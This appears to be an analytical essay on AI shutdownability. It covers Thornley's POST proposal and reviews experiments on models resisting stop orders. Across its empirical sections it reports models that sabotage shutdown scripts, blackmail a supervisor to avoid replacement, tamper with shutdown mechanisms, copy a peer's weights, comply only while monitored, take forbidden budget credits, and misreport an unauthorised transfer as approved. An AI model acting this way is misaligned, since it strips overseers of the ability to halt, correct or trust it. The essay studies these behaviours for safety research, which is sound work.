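Thornley doubts that training can sufficiently assure developers that an agent has such an aversion. Developers could penalise an agent whenever it blocks a human's path to the button, and it might learn never to do that. But it could still mislead the human, make threats, enlist another agent, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that don't respond to the button. Developers could train against each method and still not know whether the agent had acquired a general aversion or only a list of specific ones. If the order were to stop renting computing time, the methods would include paying a year in advance, opening a second account and asking another agent to rent the computers.

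The aversion might also be too weak. If the value of running rises from 10 to 50, preventing the press is worth 45.4 before the penalty and leaving the button alone is worth 27. A penalty of 3, which was enough before, is now far below the 18.4 required. The agent could therefore behave well throughout training and interfere when it first meets an unusually good opportunity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets the stricter target that, once the human has asked for a shutdown, blocking it should always be worse for the agent than some other option. No finite penalty achieves this if the value of continuing has no upper limit.

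Thorstad answers that developers need to train this aversion by hand only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and to resist requests to stop. He writes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley asks whether developers could be confident that an agent would never interfere, and Thorstad asks whether we have good reason to expect that it would interfere catastrophically. Someone can consistently answer no to both. The laboratory's order concerns a case between no interference and catastrophe, because an agent with decent values may still exceed a spending limit.

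### Removing the preference for a longer run

Another approach is to design an agent that has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility that makes a press exactly as good as no press. In the example, the agent would receive 6 extra units if the overseer pressed the button, which raises the value of being halted from 4 to 10. Thornley sees some promise in this, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to be reliably shutdownable.

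Thornley's own proposal gives up complete preferences. A trajectory is the whole course of a run, from its start until the agent shuts down. The proposal, called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), has two parts:

- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.
- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.

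The fact-discovering agent would still prefer five facts to four when both runs are the same length. But it would have no preference between a short run with five facts and a long run with any number from zero to five. An agent with complete preferences can't have this pattern, because if it is indifferent between two options, anything better than one must also be better than the other.

In this work, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference between options if it chooses among them at random. If the agent knows exactly what each action leads to, POST therefore makes it pick a run length at random and then choose the best run of that length. Thornley shows that when outcomes are uncertain, POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, when options leave the same run lengths possible, the agent adds up each option's expected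 utilities given each length, without weighting them by how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest sum.

Suppose a short run is worth 4 and a long run 10, and preventing the button press lowers the value of either run by 1. If preventing the press raises the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%, an ordinary maximiser prevents it, because the expected value is 8.4 rather than 7. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds the values of the two runs without weighting them by probability. The sum is 4 + 10 = 14 for leaving the button alone and 3 + 9 = 12 for preventing the press, so the agent leaves the button alone. But if preventing the press doesn't lower the value of either run, both sums are 14 and the rule doesn't exclude prevention, so the agent may interfere at random.

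### Training for neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to satisfy POST in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent enters a square with a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4.

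The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without being able to remember its earlier choices. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1,
- a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length,
- k is the number of available lengths, and
- m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose.

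Suppose the third round has two available lengths and λ = 0.9. If the agent chose the long run in both earlier rounds, collecting the best coin earns 0.9 in another long run and about 1.11 in a short one. The formula rewards variety, and because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can get variety only by choosing at random.

Cullen and colleagues score the result with two measures from an earlier study of simpler agents, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length L:

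Neutrality = −Σ P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l).

With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half of the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them nine times out of ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l),

where C is the value of the coins collected. An agent that takes the coin worth 2 in a short run scores 1, as does one that takes the coin worth 4 in a long run.

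The table shows scores on grids and prompts that the agents had not seen in training. PPO and A2C are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The language model (Llama-3.2-3B) chose among written descriptions of the possible actions.

| Agent | Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | Reward for varied lengths | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
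| A2C | Reward for varied lengths | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | Ordinary reward | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model | Reward for varied lengths | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The grid agents with ordinary rewards did better on their training grids but worse on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the other agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

These scores show that the training produced the intended random choice, but they don't show what an agent would do to avoid shutdown. In a further test with 100 prompts, the language model could influence a human overseer in order to run for longer. Influencing the overseer raised the model's expected reward but lowered its reward for any given run length. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the one with the new training 47 per cent. An agent that followed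 Neutrality+ would never do so, and a model that answered at random would do so about 50 per cent of the time.

A later online write-up, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives stronger evidence from two larger models. In 500 prompts, each model could again give up something to make a longer run more likely. Training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both final figures are well below a half, so extra randomness doesn't explain them. In control tests, Qwen became nearly indifferent when it could influence shutdown without giving anything up, as the theory predicts. Llama still tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so was better on every measure, which suggests it had partly learned to avoid the subject.

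Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than a general aversion to manipulation, because developers can easily observe how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct comparison to future work.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform worse. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each run length but ignores that it could often achieve more by making the run longer.

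The example with two coins confirms this. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and collects 4. A neutral agent collects 2 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 3, a loss of 25 per cent. If the larger coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. Thorstad is right that the amount lost can grow without limit, but with two equally likely lengths the share lost can't exceed half. With ten equally likely lengths, only one of which pays well, it can approach 90 per cent.

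Both agents in this example score 1 for Usefulness, so the measure doesn't reflect the loss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They didn't use that measure because an agent that maximised it would have to prefer the longer run, contrary to POST. The higher Usefulness of their grid agents therefore doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

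Thornley replies that, in an uncertain world, neutral agents act roughly like a person who is certain they cannot influence when they will die. Such a person could still work competently. The reply is convincing for tasks where someone else decides how long the agent runs. If the laboratory sets the end date of the simulation project, the agent loses little by not trying to change it.

The loss is larger when the agent ought to keep itself running. Suppose a server is 50 per cent likely to fail and end the run early, and maintenance would lower this to 10 per cent but use up 1 unit of value. With the same values as before, an ordinary agent does the maintenance because its expected value is 8.4 with it and 7 without it. A neutral agent doesn't do it if it treats the failure as another way for a run to end, so it loses 1.4 units on average. The laboratory would have to assign the maintenance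 to someone else or reward it separately.

### A halt that leaves the agent running

POST offers no such protection for an order to stop renting computing time, because an agent that obeys can run for as long as one that refuses. Suppose 12 months of work is worth 10 with extra computers and 4 without them. Both runs last 12 months, so POST allows the agent to prefer refusing. Training for Usefulness encourages this preference, since it rewards the agent for achieving as much as possible in a run of any given length. The same is true of an order to switch to another task, or to pause without changing the date on which the agent shuts down.

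A reply published with the later write-up similarly concedes that POST doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents if doing so helps for each possible run length. The reply adds that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing in order to avoid an earlier shutdown, so people would probably notice. This is less reassuring for a spending limit, because an agent might hide its purchases simply to keep the computers, which are useful however long the run lasts.

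Neutrality can even make a spending limit harder to enforce. Suppose obeying the limit is worth 6 in a long run and 3 in a short one, while refusing is worth 10 and 4. The overseer threatens to shut down an agent that refuses, which raises the chance of a short run from 10 to 90 per cent. An ordinary maximiser obeys, because obeying is worth 5.7 on average and refusing is worth 4.6. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ignores how its choices affect the length of the run, so it compares 6 + 3 = 9 with 10 + 4 = 14 and refuses despite the threat. A fine of 3 units for refusing, whether the run is long or short, would deter it by reducing the total for refusing to 8. The overseer could also carry out the threat, and the agent would not use resources to prevent the shutdown.

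A designer could try to extend the idea by removing the agent's preferences between trajectories with different amounts of computing time. The agent would then have no reason to pay for a way around the limit, but when the laboratory had set no limit, it would also choose at random how much computing time to rent.

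## Comparing the prediction with how trained models behave

An AI model that refuses to stop may have misunderstood the order, doubted who sent it or put its assigned task first. Refusal alone is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism described by the power-seeking theorems, in which halting cuts the agent off from outcomes that its goal might favour. If this mechanism governs a trained model, its refusals should depend on which outcomes halting would cut off.

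As in the earlier example of a resource cap, refusal should become more common across many goals as a halt instruction removes more outcomes. If refusing has a disadvantage, refusal should also become more common as the halt gets longer. We can't see this pattern in an experiment with only one task.

Training for obedience could keep a model's refusal rate near zero no matter what resources the order takes away. The theorems would still be true of optimal agents, but they would predict that model's behavior poorly. A high refusal rate that doesn't vary with the resources taken away would suggest confusion or some cause other than power-seeking.

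### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown test of language models. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen models to fetch a series of maths problems with a command and solve each one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction to allow shutdown.

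When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when a clearer version said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the message gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

Shutdown removes the same options however the instruction is worded, so the number of options lost can't explain the fall from 72 to 2 per cent. An agent that weighs its task against the instruction would behave this way, because stronger wording gives it more reason to obey.

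The original study also found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, according to a one-week replication published by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, so an overseer can't assume that a rule there will have the most influence.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. Their team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment 1,000 times per condition and counted the model as complying only if it used the command immediately.

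| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the model should keep using the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No precedence rule, and shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

This measure is strict. Under the first condition, the other responses included attempts to submit the answers early or save them, which aren't sabotage. In its written reasoning, the model also sometimes mistook the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle.

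The last condition is the most informative about the theorems. Shutdown still ended everything the model could do, but it no longer prevented the model from finishing its task, and resistance disappeared. Resistance also disappeared in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. An unfinished task explains the resistance better than a general tendency to keep options open.

The threat to wipe and replace the model is harder to interpret. Thorstad treats it as a reason for the shutdown, which might make compliance more likely. But it also makes the loss permanent, which should increase resistance if the theorems' mechanism applies, and no resistance was observed. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, since zero refusals in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

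The replication that BlueDot published found resistance in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with o4-mini, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original study. With clarified prompts, it found none in another 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Palisade's own clarified prompts had not eliminated resistance, and the DeepMind team confirmed that they worked less well than its own. The rate of resistance therefore depends on the exact wording, even among instructions that all give shutdown priority.

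Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the behaviour they predicted, and the reasoning does match Omohundro's example of the chess program. However, the experiments show that a one-sentence instruction can make stopping more important than the task. Counting possible tasks leaves this out, because the agent's goal then includes the instruction as well as the task.

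The defenders also doubt that overseers can write such a sentence for every unwanted means to an end. A prompt that makes a model accept shutdown might not stop it from hiding its purchases, and training on longer tasks might strengthen this kind of reasoning. These concerns about future systems are reasonable, but a maths test can't settle them.

An experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, described by Thorstad, suggests that models can resist shutdown even without an assigned task. In one version, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same goals as they did. Most of the models still used blackmail. Some distrusted the assurance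 about the replacement, and others asserted that self-preservation was critical. However, the experiment didn't vary how many options the shutdown removed, and the dramatic story may have led the models to role-play.

### Stop requests during ordinary software work

In the ShutdownMod tests described earlier, Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recordings of more varied work. Besides the two software benchmarks, they used SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They planned 63,000 tests, using 50 tasks or sessions from each source, ten interruption points, six requests and seven models. In each test, they recorded what the model tried to do next and blocked any further work on the task.

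Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. On SWE-chat, the rate was 6.1 per cent for Qwen, 1.8 per cent for Kimi, 1.7 per cent for DeepSeek and zero for the other four models. If these models had goals drawn at random from the orbits in the theorems and pursued them well, non-compliance should have been far more common.

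The rates also depended on the request:

| Request | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled, changes will not be used | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Direct order to stop | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Emergency halt by a human overseer | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Production incident needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
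| Token budget nearly used up | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

All six requests tell the agent to end its work, so they remove nearly the same options. Models complied most often when the team no longer wanted the work, as we would expect if they were trying to finish a useful task. But the requests also differ in tone and apparent source, which could explain the difference in compliance.

Some of the failures may not be resistance. In 46 per cent of the classified failures after a direct order on SWE-chat, the model accepted the order in words but chose the command for postponing it. Others are harder to excuse, because in 61 per cent of all the failures on SWE-chat, the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine.

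Of the six requests, the one about the token budget is closest to an order to stop using resources, although it ends the whole task instead of capping token use. In the runs without a signature check, it had the highest failure rate on both benchmarks, at 20.6 and 31.1 per cent. After one such request, Kimi treated the order to stop as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An overseer who mentions a budget when ordering an agent to stop should therefore make clear that the agent may not use what remains.

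Biyani and colleagues also compared requests at different points in the recording. Whether an agent loses more by stopping early or late depends on how its goal rewards progress. At γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 1 per step loses about 8.8 if it stops with 20 steps left and 1.9 if it stops with two left. An agent that earns 10 only on finishing loses about 1.2 with 20 steps left and 8.1 with two left. The theorems can therefore be consistent with stronger resistance early or late in the task.

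On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent in the last, and more models said they had nearly finished when asked late in the recording. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Much of the early non-compliance there came from models that thought the request was suspicious. Without those responses, the rate was about 1.1 per cent at the beginning, 3.5 per cent around the middle and 1.6 per cent at the end. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. Position in a recording doesn't measure the work remaining, so these figures are only a rough test of how the length of the future affects refusal.

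The models may have behaved well because they recognised a test. External AI judges gave the SWE-chat transcripts an average score of 0.79 for looking like an evaluation, about the same as the 0.81 they gave to real deployment transcripts. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. Since compliance was also high on SWE-chat, easily recognisable tests probably don't explain all of it. But Biyani and colleagues gave the models no chance to stop the overseer from sending a request, and tested only goals that came from the task, not goals a model might have acquired in training.

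### Protecting other models

Yujin Potter and colleagues gave models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, reports that all seven models sometimes protected the other model without being told to. They inflated its evaluation scores, tampered with the shutdown mechanism, complied only while someone was monitoring them, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another server. When the other model was a trusted peer, Gemini 3 Pro disabled shutdown in up to 95 per cent of trials and copied the weights in up to 97 per cent.

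These models could have been keeping their own options open. In the theorems, an agent's options are the outcomes it can reach itself. If an agent can reach four outcomes alone and four more with another model's help, shutting down the helper removes half of its options, while shutting down a model that will never help it removes none. If the agent is protecting its options, then, it should protect useful peers much more than useless or hostile ones.

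Dietrich reports that the model protected peers much less often when it had only had bad experiences with them, but it still sometimes did so. The difference between trusted and hostile peers fits both option-keeping and loyalty learned from human writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeals process. A wish to finish the task can't explain this behavior, since protecting the peer interfered with the assigned work.

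A peer's presence also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash tampered with its shutdown mechanism in 2.3 per cent of trials when alone and in nearly all trials when a peer was present. Its written reasoning included the concern that the peer would lose a collaborator, but this doesn't prove a motive. A better test would keep the history between the two models the same and vary only whether the peer could later be useful. Until someone runs that test, keeping options open remains a possible explanation, but the experiments don't favour it over learned social behaviour.

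*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's stated preference about its own replacement. Each model judges the same upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the successor. If its answer depended only on which system is better, it should be the same both times. Several capable models changed their answer in about 40 to 50 per cent of cases, but one Sonnet model did so in only 3.5 per cent. The bias was strongest when the successor was only slightly better. This could reflect a weak preference for staying in place, which decides close cases but wouldn't justify a refusal with serious downsides. However, the models only stated a choice and didn't have to resist anyone to carry it out.

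### Orders about money and computing time

Few experiments directly test whether an agent keeps spending money or using computing time after an order to stop. The nearest is by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Three of the tasks concern resources:

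- A team's cloud budget is too small, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval.
- The agent has to submit a job that needs graphics processors (GPUs) before a deadline, and can use an account with a higher quota that isn't assigned to it.
- A cost-control system is about to end a training run, and the agent can disable the system instead of saving the run and asking for more time.

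Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The tasks came in eight versions with 210 runs each, including these six:

| Version | Agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official procedure can't complete the task | 17.6% |

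The comparison between the two permitted versions is good evidence that usefulness matters, because agents almost never took the shortcut when it no longer helped. They took a forbidden shortcut most often when it was the only way to finish, which supports the basic idea of instrumental convergence. Even then, they stayed within the rules in more than four runs out of five, and emphasising the importance of success made no difference.

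Behaviour varied by both model and task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17 per cent of runs. Three of the seven tasks, including the one that involved taking another team's credits, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four, including the GPU account and the cost-control system, accounted for 13. A resource's usefulness is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will do to get it.

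Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in 83 of the 86 cases, the agent had taken the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official procedure first. When safe savings still left the cloud budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort out the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some models also misreported what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

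In a follow-up, the two Gemini models broke the rules in 13 of 18 runs when they could not finish the task otherwise. A reminder of the policy, a clear limit in the prompt or an approved way to report being blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but the last remedy is particularly relevant to a halt on resource use, because an agent that needs more computing time can report that instead of buying it.

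The study doesn't test the theorems' full prediction. The rules applied from the beginning, so no overseer stopped an agent that had been spending with permission. The versions also didn't vary how many future uses of a resource an agent would lose, or how long it would lose them.

Agents can also overspend without meaning to disobey. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five frontier agents could estimate what they still needed to spend. The agents were too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed, instead of warning the user. The correlation between performance and budget awareness was only about 0.35. Stopping early would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed attempts. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs used up a budget of 5 million tokens before the agent had declared its task complete. A record of excess spending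 therefore isn't enough to show that an agent refused an order, because the agent may have lost track of its budget.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A test could use an agent like the laboratory's, which rents computing time for many different projects. In each run, the overseer sends an order to stop renting, but the rental service still accepts the agent's requests. The agent can obey, continue renting or report that it needs more. The researchers would assign the following conditions at random:

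- *The current project.* It is either finished or impossible to finish without more computing time.
- *Later uses.* The agent knows that it will receive one of eight further projects. The order makes either one or seven of them impossible.
- *Duration.* The order applies for a day or for the rest of the year. Refusing has a small fixed cost, so that the length of the halt can affect whether refusing is worthwhile.
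- *Precedence.* The prompt either ranks the order above every project or contains a neutral sentence of the same length.
- *Authority.* The agent either can or can't verify who sent the order.
- *Information.* The agent either sees its current spending or has to keep track of it.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) uses a neutral sentence as a placebo to separate the effect of telling an agent its budget from the effect of adding any sentence to the prompt. It also enforces the same limit whether or not the agent knows about it. Without this control, researchers might attribute a change in spending to the announcement when the limit itself had cut the run short.

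The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Refusal should be more common when |
|---|---|
| Keeping options open | The order removes more later projects or lasts longer, even if the current one is finished |
| Unfinished task | The current project needs more computing time |
| Ambiguous instructions | The prompt doesn't say that the order comes first |
| Doubt about the sender | The agent can't verify the order |
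| Poor budget tracking | The agent has to keep track of its spending |

More than one explanation may be correct. If the agent keeps renting resources mainly when its current project needs them, that confirms that the resources are useful for the task, but not that the agent protects its options more generally. The clearest support for the theorems' mechanism would be refusal that rises with the number of later projects at stake, in runs where the current project is finished, the agent has verified the order, and the prompt ranks the order first. None of the other explanations predicts that rise.

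The researchers should repeat this with many kinds of projects, because the theorems concern most goals. They could also include models that acquired goals in training, since an instruction may override a task in the prompt more easily than it would override a trained preference.

Another version would test whether agents try to prevent an order from affecting them, by letting them pay for a year's computing time before any order arrives. Some agents might prepay just because it is cheaper, so a comparison group would face the same prices but know that no order could come. If agents prepay more often when they expect an order, they may be trying to avoid it.

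Researchers need about 1,100 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2 to 4 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 210 runs per condition, as in *Instrumental Choices*, they would probably miss a rise that small.
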